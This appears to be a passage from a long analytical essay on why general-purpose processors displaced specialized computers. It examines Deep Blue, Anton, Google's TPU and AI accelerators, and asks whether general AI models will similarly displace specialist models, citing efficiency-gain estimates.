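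The 8% figure for the later period is more doubtful. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, traced the apparent slowdown to a change in Intel's pricing. The official index tracked the price of each chip model. In 2000 and 2001, Intel cut the listed price of every desktop model within a year of introducing it, because better models had come out, so the index captured the improvement. By the mid-2000s, Intel often left the prices of older models unchanged. If a new chip is twice as fast as last year's and both sell for $200, the price of performance has halved, but an index that tracks only changes in each model's own price shows no change.

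To avoid this problem, Byrne and colleagues estimated how chip prices varied with scores on standard performance tests, using prices from early in each model's life. The table gives the average yearly change in price for the same performance.

| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Byrne and colleagues' preferred index | −42% | −46% | −42% |

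An earlier version of the study by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015) estimated that prices fell 43% a year in 2008–13, the period Thompson and Spanuth used, against 8% in the official index. That is a 75% yearly gain in performance per dollar. At that rate, a speed-up of about 49 times would have been needed to justify making 150,000 specialized chips, compared with 1.5 times under the official index. Prices in the study's preferred index fell at almost the same rate as in 2000–04, so on this evidence specialized chips had not become any easier to justify by 2013.

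That conclusion probably goes too far in the other direction, because general-purpose chips did gain speed more slowly. On the performance tests, Intel's desktop processors improved by 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. The last figure counts extra cores, which many programs could not use. The listed prices of newly introduced chips fell by about 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Combining the 29% gain in speed with the 11% fall in price gives roughly a 45% yearly gain in performance per dollar, and a required speed-up of about 11 times.

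Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, note that microprocessor prices now change mostly when new products replace old ones, which makes adjusting for quality especially important. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses a performance test when it makes this adjustment for desktop microprocessors.

#### Chips that last 47 years

The estimate of 27,000 chips depends on a comparison over 47 years, and nobody keeps a processor that long. But the estimate is still plausible if the buyer keeps the specialized chip for only ten years. The chip would cost $1,160, compared with $250 for ten years of general chips. At λ = 8%, it would be 6.6 times as fast as those chips on average, for 4.6 times the money. A buyer who badly needed speed might accept that.

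The buyer could also spend the $1,160 on eleven general chips and run them together. On a program that divides up well, they would do more work than the specialized chip until they needed replacing. The model leaves out this option because its buyer uses one general chip at a time. The omission is serious for scientific computing, where clusters won customers by using many cheap processors at once.

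The model also gives an odd result when the number of chips is large. With 600,000 specialized chips, each would cost $100, the same as a general chip, and *T* would be four years. At λ = 48%, the specialized chip would need a speed-up of 2.4 to be worth buying, so the buyer should reject a chip that costs the same and is twice as fast. This happens because the general chip's speed rises continuously in the model, even though a real buyer gets no improvement until the next purchase. Thompson and Spanuth defend the simplification by arguing that users tend to replace some of their computers all the time. Large companies do, but they could replace their specialized chips gradually too.

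#### Interest, electricity and software

The model does not include an interest rate. A buyer pays for the specialized chip at once but spreads the payments for general chips over many years. At 8% interest, a $100 chip bought eight years from now costs only $54 in today's money, which favors the general chips. But the specialized chip has its biggest advantage in the early years, and people usually value sooner results more. Adding interest could therefore shift the answer either way.

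The calculation also leaves out electricity, although Thompson and Spanuth count lower energy use among the main benefits of specialized chips. Including it would usually make specialization more attractive for a phone or a large data center. But it would have made a Cray less attractive to a laboratory choosing between one and some workstations in 1990, because the Cray's ECL circuits used so much power.

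The $30 million fixed cost is for a chip made with older manufacturing technology. With the newest technology, the fixed cost was $80 million in 2018, and the number of chips needed rises in proportion. In the tenfold case at λ = 48%, it rises from 167,000 to about 445,000.

Thompson and Spanuth include the cost of rewriting software only in an extension of their model. They estimate it at $11 per line of code, assuming a programmer writes five lines an hour. Rewriting a 100,000-line program costs about $1 million, which raises the number of chips needed by only 3% or 4%. But rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million. If the whole cost were charged to one specialized chip, the tenfold case at λ = 8% would need nearly half a million chips instead of 27,000.

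Having to rewrite software also makes it expensive to switch back, which helps explain why car makers and climate researchers kept using vector supercomputers after clusters had become much cheaper.

The exact volumes are unreliable because so many of the inputs are doubtful, but the direction of the effects is more reliable. A larger speed-up or a larger market helps the specialized chip, and faster improvement in general chips hurts it whenever buyers must keep it longer. Thompson and Spanuth use the model to argue that computing is now splitting into separate specialized fields, a claim that relies heavily on the slowdown after 2005.

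### What does this explain about the three machines?

The rule for how long a lead lasts fits Lisp machines best. In Symbolics' own comparison of January 1987, its 3640 was 2.1 times as fast as a 10 MHz microprocessor, a lead that lasts less than two years at 52% a year. It was 1.3 times as fast as the 16 MHz version of the same chip, a lead that lasts about eight months. Symbolics' revenue began to fall that year. Lisp machine makers needed a higher *h* in the formula, but a market of a few thousand machines could not pay for it.

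The formula covers only speed at one task. It leaves out buyers who wanted to run other software on the same computer and might have chosen a workstation even if it had been somewhat slower at Lisp. It also leaves out the collapse of demand for expert systems and the management problems at Symbolics.

The volume argument applies less well to the Connection Machine. A full-size CM-2 contained 4,096 custom processor chips, so 30 machines would have used more than 120,000, a substantial number even by the standards of Thompson and Spanuth's model. Thinking Machines had more trouble with its other fixed costs, such as the network and the system software, which it had to recover from a small number of complete computers.

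A break-even calculation also assumes a known speed-up on a known task, so it doesn't account for the many intended customers in AI who had no suitable program to run on the machine. Competition between general and specialized chips doesn't explain why Thinking Machines failed after adopting commodity processors itself, while some rivals that did the same survived.

The rule about catching up is misleading for vector supercomputers, because most of their customers had left by 2003, before a microprocessor could match a vector processor. McCalpin's programs ran more than 100 times as fast on a supercomputer as on a 1989 workstation. If vector processors had not improved, microprocessors improving at 52% a year would have caught up around 2000. But vector processors did improve, and in 2003 each one in the Earth Simulator was still about four times as fast as a microprocessor in its nearest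 rival.

Price better explains how a slower chip could win. Supercomputers were much faster than microprocessors, but even LaMaster's cautious estimate in 1989 gave the two about the same speed per dollar. A laboratory could make up for slower processors by buying more of them, if its programmers could divide up the work.

The formulas leave out Cray Research's long reliance on ECL circuits, the US tariffs on Japanese vector machines, and the time scientists lost by sharing one supercomputer.

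### Why household motors became specialized

General-purpose products do not always beat specialized ones, even when they start well. Thompson and Spanuth compare processors with household electric motors, which by the early twentieth century were small enough for kitchen appliances but still expensive. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, or 28% of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company offered a "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive several hand-operated appliances in turn, so a family needed only one motor.

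Manufacturers built a different motor into each product. A small hand-held fan now uses about 4 watts and a powerful blender 1,400, and no single design could serve both because powerful motors stayed expensive and cheap ones weak. If sales had paid for rapid improvement, as they did with processors, a single cheap motor might eventually have been powerful enough for every appliance. Thompson and Spanuth conclude that the main difference between motors and processors was how fast performance per dollar improved.

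Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, likewise stress the "precipitous price decline" of information technology when they compare it with electrification. But Thompson and Spanuth give no yearly improvement rate for motors, and other differences could have produced the same result. A fan gains nothing from a 1,400-watt motor, while people nearly always found a use for a faster processor. Moving one motor from the sewing machine to the mixer was also a nuisance. Appliance makers eventually sold enough of each appliance to easily recover the cost of designing a motor for it. With a market that large, specialized motors might well have won even if the universal motor had improved much faster.

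## When does specialized hardware keep its lead?

Specialized products won in household motors, and some specialized computers have also stayed ahead for a long time, though accounts of the industry tend to dwell on those that failed. The chess computer Deep Blue and Anton, a machine for simulating molecules, each had around 500 custom chips and started far ahead of ordinary processors. Within a decade, a program on commodity hardware could, like Deep Blue, beat a world chess champion, but Anton's successors were still well ahead of ordinary processors 13 years after the first Anton began work.

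### Deep Blue's chess chips

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. Its 30 ordinary IBM workstation processors controlled 480 chips that did nothing but play chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes these chips, which Hsu designed.

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and chooses the move that leads to the best outcome the opponent cannot prevent. When Deep Blue looked 12 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, one of its workstation processors searched the first four moves, reaching about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched the next four, reaching about a million. Software controlled the search through these first eight moves, but the chess chips, which searched the last four, handled more than 99% of the positions.

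Each chip had a grid of 64 small circuits, one for each square of the board. To find a capture, the circuits that held the moving side's pieces sent signals along every line of attack. The chip picked the most valuable enemy piece that the signals reached. That piece's square then sent signals in the reverse direction to find the least valuable piece that could take it. Software would waste time working out every attack to get one move, but the circuits did it all at once.

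Other circuits on the chess chip scored features such as king safety. The chip processed a position in about ten clock cycles, while a general-purpose processor needed up to 40,000 instructions for the same work. One chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second on about a watt, and the whole machine sustained 200 million positions per second.

In one of Hsu's tests, a hardware bug slowed an early chip to 7–14% of its normal speed, which made it about as fast as the best commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro PC. The PC was therefore searching roughly 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second, and the full Deep Blue was 600 to 1,400 times as fast. If their speed grew 52% a year, microprocessors would have needed 15 to 17 years to catch up.

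The slowed-down chip still won all ten games against two leading PC programs, so both its chess knowledge and its speed helped. Hsu warned against reading too much into such scores, because his chips kept exploiting the same few weaknesses in their opponents.

### Better programs on slower processors

In late 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial PC program, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). It ran on a computer with two Intel Core 2 Duo processors, according to a comment in Coding Horror's *Chess*. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, reports that at one point in the match it searched 9.46 million positions per second, about a twentieth of Deep Blue's rate.

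The score slightly overstates Deep Fritz's advantage. Kramnik had a drawn position in the second game but overlooked a checkmate in one move. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, Deep Fritz would have won 3.5–2.5, the same score as Deep Blue.

Deep Blue kept its lead in raw speed for much longer. Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* estimates that twenty years after the Kasparov match, a PC with eight cores searched about a tenth as many positions per second as Deep Blue. By then the difference hardly mattered, because a program called Pocket Fritz 4 had already reached grandmaster level on a 528 MHz mobile phone in 2009.

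Programmers had found ways to play better chess while searching fewer positions. *Measuring hardware overhang*, published online in 2020, reports an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a much later chess program, played thousands of games with limits on how many positions it could search. The results suggest that Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov's rating on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a PC processor from 1994. The estimate is rough because the experiment did not use a real 486 and allowed the program a modern amount of memory. But it implies that better software reduced the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which is similar to Deep Blue's whole speed advantage over a PC.

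Hsu's team could adjust some of the chip's behavior through software, which set the weight of each feature in the score. The team changed these weights between games against Kasparov. But the basic search procedure was built into the circuits. Experiments had suggested that Deep Blue would play much better if it followed forcing moves more deeply at every level of the search. The team left this out of the chip because it seemed too risky in the time available. A PC programmer could try the same idea in an afternoon and delete it if it failed.

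New chips could have kept the speed advantage. Hsu estimated that a redesigned chip on a newer manufacturing process could search 30 million positions per second, and that a later one with four chess processors could be faster than the entire 1997 machine. He was starting a company to make a chess chip for consumers, and hoped that a desktop computer with one could beat the world champion by 2000. Probably few people would have bought one, because PC programs were already beating grandmasters in fast games and most players had no use for a stronger opponent.

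### Anton

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, put its first full-size Anton into operation in October 2008. David Shaw, a former computer science professor who made a fortune with a hedge fund, pays for the laboratory.

Anton simulates the movement of every atom in a protein and the water around it. It calculates the forces on each atom, moves the atoms slightly, and repeats the calculation from their new positions. Each step typically covers 2.5 femtoseconds (quadrillionths of a second), but many important changes in proteins take microseconds or milliseconds. Simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps. Because each step starts from the result of the last, the computer cannot work on several at once and has to make every step faster.

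In *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, Shaw, Dror and colleagues tested Anton on a standard problem with 23,558 atoms. With 512 chips, Anton simulated 16.4 microseconds per day, taking about 13 microseconds of real time per step. The fastest earlier run of the same problem, on a cluster of 512 computers with Intel Xeon processors, simulated 0.471 microseconds per day. Anton was 35 times as fast as that run and over 100 times as fast as scientists' usual cluster runs, which simulated about 0.1 microseconds per day.

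The cluster set its record using only two of the eight cores in each computer. Clusters had displaced vector supercomputers by using many cheap processors, but here using more cores or more computers slowed the simulation because they had to exchange more data. A simulation step on Anton involved thousands of messages per chip. Anton's network delivered a message in tens of nanoseconds, whereas a message between two computers in a cluster took microseconds.

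#### Changing the algorithm to fit the chip

Each Anton chip had 32 fixed-function circuits that calculated the force between two nearby particles, and programmable processors for everything else. On an ordinary processor, calculating these forces took 64% of the running time in a typical simulation. By Amdahl's law, speeding up only that part could make the program at most 2.8 times as fast.

Shaw and his colleagues therefore moved more of the work into the fast circuits. Simulation programs calculate electrical forces directly for pairs of atoms within a set distance, and use a grid to approximate the forces from atoms farther away. A larger distance means more pairs but allows a coarser grid. Increasing the distance from 9 to 13 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) roughly doubled the time per step on an ordinary processor, from 88.5 to 184.5 milliseconds, but cut it on Anton from 39.2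 to 15.4 microseconds.

The group also developed a method that treated the grid points as particles, so the same circuits could handle them. After these changes, the programmable processors were left with only the work that takes 4% of the time on an ordinary processor. Even if they had been no faster than that processor, Amdahl's law would have allowed a 25-fold speed-up.

The group used this machine to simulate 1,031 microseconds of a small protein's motion. The longest comparable simulation before that covered 10 microseconds and took more than three months.

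#### Three generations

*The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) gives these figures for the three Anton chips. Each year is when the laboratory sent the finished design for manufacturing.

| | Anton 1 | Anton 2 | Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Manufacturing process | 90 nm | 40 nm | 7 nm |
| Transistors | 0.2 billion | 2 billion | 31.8 billion |
| Circuits for forces between pairs | 32 | 76 | 528 |
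| Power | 30 watts | 190 watts | 360 watts |

Shaw and Moraes (2021) report in *Anton 3* that the new machine was about ten times as fast as Anton 2 and more than 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer then available. The lead was smaller for single chips. Adam Butts, who led the physical design, said in a talk reported by The Next Platform that one Anton 3 chip was about 20 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, a leading GPU of the time. The lead is probably larger for whole machines because adding more GPUs does little to speed up a simulation of modest size, which was also the problem with the Xeon cluster.

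All these comparisons come from Anton's makers and date from 2021. Nvidia has released three more generations of GPUs since then, so the lead may well be smaller in late 2026, but biologists still want time on the machine. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center now runs an Anton 3 for outside researchers, and a National Academies committee reviews their proposals.

### Why Anton lasted longer

The chess machine and Anton both began with leads that faster microprocessors alone would have needed many years to erase. They differed mainly in how settled the method was. Chess programmers were trying to win and could use any search they liked. Anton's users wanted a particular calculation, based on laws of motion that nobody expected to change, so programmers could make it more efficient but had far less freedom to avoid it.

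Shaw's group also designed the machine to allow for some change. The circuits that calculated forces looked up their formulas in tables that users could replace, and the programmable processors handled the less regular parts of the work.

Anton could still lose in the way that Deep Blue did, because biologists ultimately want answers about molecules, and these need not come from full simulations. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon describe in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* how scientists in many fields now train neural networks to approximate simulations that need a lot of computation. The scientists explore many possibilities quickly with the network, then check the promising ones with the full simulation. The network is reliable only for cases similar to its training data, so for now this approach also creates a need for simulations.

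Anton would probably have failed as a commercial product. By late 2009 the laboratory had built four 512-chip machines, for a total of 2,048 chips. Thompson and Spanuth's model requires far more than that to justify a specialized chip with a hundredfold speed-up, even when general-purpose chips improve slowly. The model's $30 million fixed cost would come to almost $15,000 per Anton chip.

Shaw didn't need to recover the money. The Next Platform put his net worth at $7.5 billion in 2021 and the Anton team at just under 40 people. The team had no customers to lose, so it could let five years pass before the second chip and eight before the third. The US National Institutes of Health pays $3.15 million over five years to run the Pittsburgh machine, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *$3.15M from NIH To Fund Operation of Third-Generation Anton Supercomputer*.

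Other specialized chips have paid for themselves. Signal processors, which filter and decode sound and radio signals, found an enormous market in mobile phones, where lower power use also extends battery life. Bitcoin miners compete to perform one fixed calculation as many times as possible, and whoever does it most cheaply earns the most. A chip that can do only this calculation suits them well, since the calculation cannot change unless the whole network agrees.

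A big market is not enough if the work doesn't suit specialized hardware. One expert told Thompson and Spanuth that people had clearly wanted a database processor for decades, but that the calculations were poorly suited to one. The most suitable computations do many operations in parallel, follow a regular pattern, need little data from memory for each operation and can use low-precision numbers. Neural networks fit nearly all of these criteria well.

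### Fast lanes and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth argue that the slowdown in general-purpose processor improvement after about 2005 is self-reinforcing. They think slower improvement has begun to weaken sales, which leaves less money to develop better processors.

When new processors are only slightly better, people keep their old ones. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that customers were replacing PCs every five or six years instead of every four. Americans kept a smartphone for 23 months on average in 2014 and 31 months in 2018. Slower replacement leaves chipmakers with less money for the next generation, and each generation costs more than the last. The cost of building an advanced chip factory rose by 11% a year for 25 years, while the chip market grew by about 5% a year. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by the mid-2010s.

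Users with suitable work then move to specialized chips, which further reduces sales of general-purpose processors. Thompson and Spanuth predict that computing will split into a fast lane and a slow lane. Deep learning, the training and use of large neural networks, is in the fast lane. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that one well-known image-recognition network ran at least 35 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. Scientists with unusual calculations are in the slow lane because too few of them need the same chip. Small companies that could share a chip but have no practical way to organize it are also in the slow lane. A cloud computing company could build a chip and rent it to them.

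Supercomputers shifted toward specialized hardware, as predicted. In 2018, for the first time, the new machines on the TOP500 list got more of their combined speed from accelerators than from general-purpose processors. The following year, nine of the ten most energy-efficient supercomputers used Nvidia GPUs.

Thompson and Spanuth's argument about factories has held up less well. They cite a forecast that chipmakers would produce 5-nanometer chips at scale by 2026, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was making them in large numbers in 2020. They also treat money spent on accelerators as lost to general-purpose computing, even though much of it supports factories that make both kinds of chip. A company that orders millions of accelerators helps pay for manufacturing technology that the makers of ordinary processors can then use. The shift to accelerators mainly reduces the money available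 for designing those processors.

### Why Google built its own chip

Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, shows how a single company can be a large enough market for a specialized chip. In 2013 Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognizing their speech with neural networks would double the computing its data centers had to do. That would have been very expensive with ordinary processors, so Google set out to build a chip that would run trained networks with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU.

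*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) describes a chip that Google designed for neural networks and had running in its data centers within 15 months. The main part of the chip was a grid of 65,536 small units, as many as the Connection Machine had processors. Each unit multiplied two 8-bit numbers and added the product to a running sum, which is most of the computation in a neural network. On Google's own neural networks, the chip was 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and server processors of the time.

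With the TPU, Google avoided several problems that had hurt the makers of Lisp machines and the Connection Machine. It knew what programs the chip would run before designing it, because it already ran them. It didn't have to persuade outside customers to rewrite their software. And because the project was short, general-purpose chips had little time to improve before the TPU was ready.

### The accelerator wall

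Moving a task to specialized hardware can make it much faster, but that gain may not be repeatable. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued that specialized chips also depend on shrinking transistors for much of their progress. They used data on thousands of chips to separate the gains due to better transistors from those due to better design. Once a chip closely fits its task, engineers can make few large improvements without adding transistors. If transistor counts stop growing, specialized chips eventually stop getting faster.

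Anton's history is consistent with this. Between the second and third generations, the machine became about ten times as fast, while the number of transistors per chip rose 16-fold, clock speed rose 70% and power use nearly doubled. Better design also helped. Most pairs of atoms are far apart and exert only weak forces on each other, so the engineers replaced some of the large force circuits with smaller, simpler ones. According to The Next Platform, this roughly doubled the rate of force calculations at a given clock speed. But most of the extra hardware came from a better manufacturing process. Hsu's plans for faster chess chips also relied on smaller transistors.

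This is a serious objection to the idea that users in the fast lane can expect rapid progress indefinitely, but a weaker one to specialized chips themselves. If transistors stop improving, general-purpose processors also lose their main source of progress, so a chip that is 20 times as fast could keep its lead for a very long time.

### Science on hardware built for AI

By 2026 AI was the dominant market for advanced computing, and Nvidia was the largest supplier of AI accelerators. Scientists who used to order the first and largest new machines now buy chips designed for much richer customers. Dongarra and colleagues call scientific computing a "specialized, policy-driven niche" built on technology made for others.

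The peak speeds of three generations of Nvidia chips illustrate the problem. The 64-bit figures are for the chips' matrix units, known as tensor cores.

| | Hopper (2022) | Blackwell (2024) | Vera Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic | 67 teraflops | 40 teraflops | 33 teraflops |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 989 teraflops | 2,250 teraflops | 4,000 teraflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 terabytes/s | 8 terabytes/s | 22 terabytes/s |

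Nvidia devotes its chips' transistors to the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. Many scientific programs need 64-bit arithmetic, and the chips' peak speed for it has halved in four years.

The last row, memory bandwidth, is much better news for science. In 1989 John McCalpin doubted that makers of mass-market chips would ever pay for the bandwidth his programs needed, but AI companies turned out to need it too. When a program adds two long rows of 64-bit numbers, at 24 bytes per addition, bandwidth allows at most 0.2 trillion additions per second on the Hopper chip and 0.9 trillion on Vera Rubin. Both rates are a tiny fraction of the chips' peak, so such a program loses nothing from the cut in 64-bit arithmetic and can run more than four times as fast on Vera Rubin.

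Programs that really are limited by 64-bit arithmetic need new algorithms. One method solves a set of equations roughly in low precision, measures the remaining error in 64-bit arithmetic, and solves for a correction in low precision. It repeats the last two steps until the error is small enough. Most of the work runs on the fast 16-bit circuits. Dongarra and colleagues expect scientists to rely increasingly on such methods, and compare those who resist to earlier users who clung to vector supercomputers.

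They also want governments to pay for new designs, including prototypes that cost tens of millions of dollars and may fail. They propose aiming for the same scientific results with a hundredth of the energy. Manufacturers are unlikely to pay for such designs while AI and cloud companies provide most of their revenue.

### A new commodity?

From a scientist's point of view, the GPU followed much the same path as the microprocessor. A product that sells in large numbers to other buyers improves quickly, and people with unusual needs rewrite their programs to use it. People who wanted better graphics in computer games paid for the GPU's early development, and AI researchers then adapted their algorithms to a chip that was already on sale.

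But the new commodity is a specialized product by the standards of 1990. It does one broad family of calculations extremely well and still needs a general-purpose processor beside it. High volume still brings economic advantages, but now to a narrower product, because one family of calculations attracts enough money to support its own chips. Neither Lisp nor semantic networks came close to attracting that much in the 1980s.

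Access to the hardware has also changed since the 1990s, when a laboratory could buy the same microprocessors as a bank. Dongarra and colleagues point out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design much of the most advanced AI hardware themselves, and often reserve the newest generations and largest clusters for their own staff and a few partners. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia are specialized computers that these companies don't have to sell to the general public.

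These chips now compete with Nvidia's more flexible GPUs, much as specialized computers once competed with microprocessors. GPUs have many more buyers to share their design costs and a large stock of existing software, while a custom chip can leave out whatever its owner doesn't need. Unlike Symbolics or Thinking Machines, Google and Amazon can afford to replace their chips regularly, so Nvidia cannot count on their designs becoming outdated. Nvidia would gain more from a shift to AI methods that the custom chips handled badly, because GPU owners could respond with new software while owners of custom chips waited for new hardware.

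## What would have to be true for the pattern to hold for AI?

Some people expect AI to repeat the history of the microprocessor. In this comparison, the microprocessor corresponds to a general model, which is trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The main examples are large language models, which can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. The specialized computer corresponds to a specialist model, which is built or trained for one task or field. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins.

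The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Microprocessors displaced specialized computers because they had far more buyers, whose purchases paid for lower prices and rapid improvement.
2. General models have far more users than any specialist model, and the money from those users also pays for rapid improvement.
3. The improvement extends to the tasks that specialist models do.
4. Makers of specialist models cannot match this improvement, or make use of it, at a cost that their smaller market will bear.
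5. Therefore, general models will displace most specialist models, including some that are better at their tasks today.

Jeff Hawkins, who leads a brain research group in Silicon Valley, draws much the same conclusion in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), writing that "most intelligent machines will be universal." He compares the coming change to the shift from early electronic machines that could only decrypt messages to computers that could run any program.

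He gives two reasons. The first is the cycle of sales and improvement that favored general-purpose computers. He also thinks that the most important uses of AI will require flexibility. A robot that paints cars should do the same thing every day, but robots that build housing on Mars would have to solve problems nobody had foreseen. This second reason would still apply if general models were expensive and improved slowly.

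Hawkins admits that a custom chip can still do any particular task faster or with less power. He writes that engineers usually choose a general-purpose computer anyway because it costs less and is more convenient.

By "universal", though, he meant a machine that keeps learning new things without erasing what it already knows, and he expected such machines to work on the same principles as the brain. He was not predicting the success of large language models; he thought the language models of the time relied on statistics and had no real knowledge. He also expected general-purpose AI to dominate only in the latter part of this century. Anyone who applies his analogy to today's models uses his economic argument without his view of how AI will work.

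### Sutton's claim about methods

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a similar-sounding claim, but about research methods. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. Search and learning make the best use of added computing power. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, while computing keeps getting cheaper.

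In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some programs used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical programs that used less knowledge of speech and much more computation.

Sutton's claim doesn't imply that general products beat specialized ones. One of his examples is Deep Blue, which used a general method, search, but ran it on chips that could only play chess. A specialist model can follow Sutton's advice completely by learning from a huge amount of data about one subject.

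The two claims are easy to confuse. *A Generalist Agent*, a 2022 Google DeepMind paper quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Bitter Lesson* (2026), restates the lesson as a historical tendency for generic models to overtake specialized approaches. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claims. They agree with Sutton that as computing grows, designers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes. But they argue that the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

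Sutton's lesson favors general models only if their developers can afford much more computing than specialists can. That may often be true, but then the advantage comes from the developers' money rather than the models' generality.

### The case for specialists

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to consist of many services that together could do almost any task. At the time, many researchers pictured it as a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler pointed out that software engineers already build complex services by combining more specialized ones, some of which only coordinate the others. Even if a learning method could learn anything, no system has the time, data and computing power to become good at everything.

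Drexler's main example is translation. A translator benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but developers who care about efficiency would train the system to spend all its computing on translating. His specialized systems can therefore have very broad knowledge, even though each does a limited job.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, also argue that spreading a fixed amount of computing over more tasks leaves less for each. Training a model on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, because settings that help with one task can hurt another. They conclude that predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry should be left to different AI systems.

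They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. The tasks people pay for have a lot in common, so practice at one often helps with another.

The argument from limited resources is stronger, but it assumes that the two developers have similar budgets. If the developer of a general model has 1,000 times as much computing power as a specialist and devotes 1% of it to the specialist's subject, that is still ten times as much as the specialist has. Intel had this kind of advantage over Symbolics. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a general system might match a specialist if it developed specialized parts internally.

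Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected to the related claim that human intelligence is specialized. They say it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these. The dispute matters less for the market, since a general model can win customers without being good at every possible task.

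### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report came out in early 2019, just before OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-2. A sympathetic critic later argued that the report had missed the importance of foundation models, general models that developers adapt to many tasks.

Suppose companies want to automate 100 tasks, and training a separate model for each would cost $100 million, or $10 billion in total. If one foundation model costs $1 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 million, the total is only $1.1 billion. The foundation model is cheaper once companies automate at least 11 tasks. The first task is very expensive to automate this way, but the rest follow quickly and cheaply, so automation could spread across the economy much more suddenly than if companies had to train a separate model for each task.

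The critic still expected many models to be specialized, because general ones cost more to run. Once developers have adapted a model to a single task, they can shrink it until it is just good enough for that task. A translation model could be fairly small, while a model that managed a company might need to be as general as possible. On this view, Drexler was right to expect many specialized services, but most of them will be adapted from a few general models.

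### From chips to models

The terms that explain the success of microprocessors all have counterparts in AI, though some fit better than others.

| Computers | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of designing a chip | Cost of research and training | A specialist can start from a model that someone else has trained |
| Cost of making one more chip | Cost of computing each answer | Copying a model is almost free, but running it is not |
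| Number of chips sold | Amount of paid use | One customer may need ten answers a day and another ten million |
| Yearly improvement of microprocessors | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given level of ability | Estimates for AI are much higher and much less certain |
| Speed-up from specialization | How much less computing a specialist needs for equally good results | A specialist may also give better results than any general model can |

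Training a model takes far more computing than using it once. By Drexler's figures, Google's neural translation systems of about 2016 needed roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹¹ to translate a sentence, so training took as much computing as translating about ten billion sentences. Training is a fixed cost that a developer can spread over any number of users, which favors the model with the most users.

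#### How fast do general models improve?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. It then compares each model's ability with the computing used to train it. Its central estimate is that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability about sixfold each year.

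If a specialist model needs a tenth as much computing as a general one for the same results, and only general models improve, by a factor of six a year, the general model catches up after ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years. A tenfold lead over microprocessors that improved by 52% a year lasted 5.5 years.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, Ho and colleagues had to know how much extra computing improves a model's ability. They had enough data to measure this in only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. Two families implied yearly gains of fourfold and fivefold, but the third implied twentyfold. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

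Other sources give rates within this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly gain from algorithms at two- to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the price of running a model with a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The estimate is based on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the combined growth from better algorithms, better chips and higher spending at about tenfold a year.

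| Yearly gain | What it measures | How long a tenfold lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Algorithms, low end of the *International AI Safety Report* | 3.3 years |
| 3.2-fold | Algorithms, from the price of running open-weight models | 2 years |
| 6-fold | Algorithms, Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | Algorithms, chips and spending together | 1 year |
| 50-fold | Algorithms, top of Ho and colleagues' range | 7 months |

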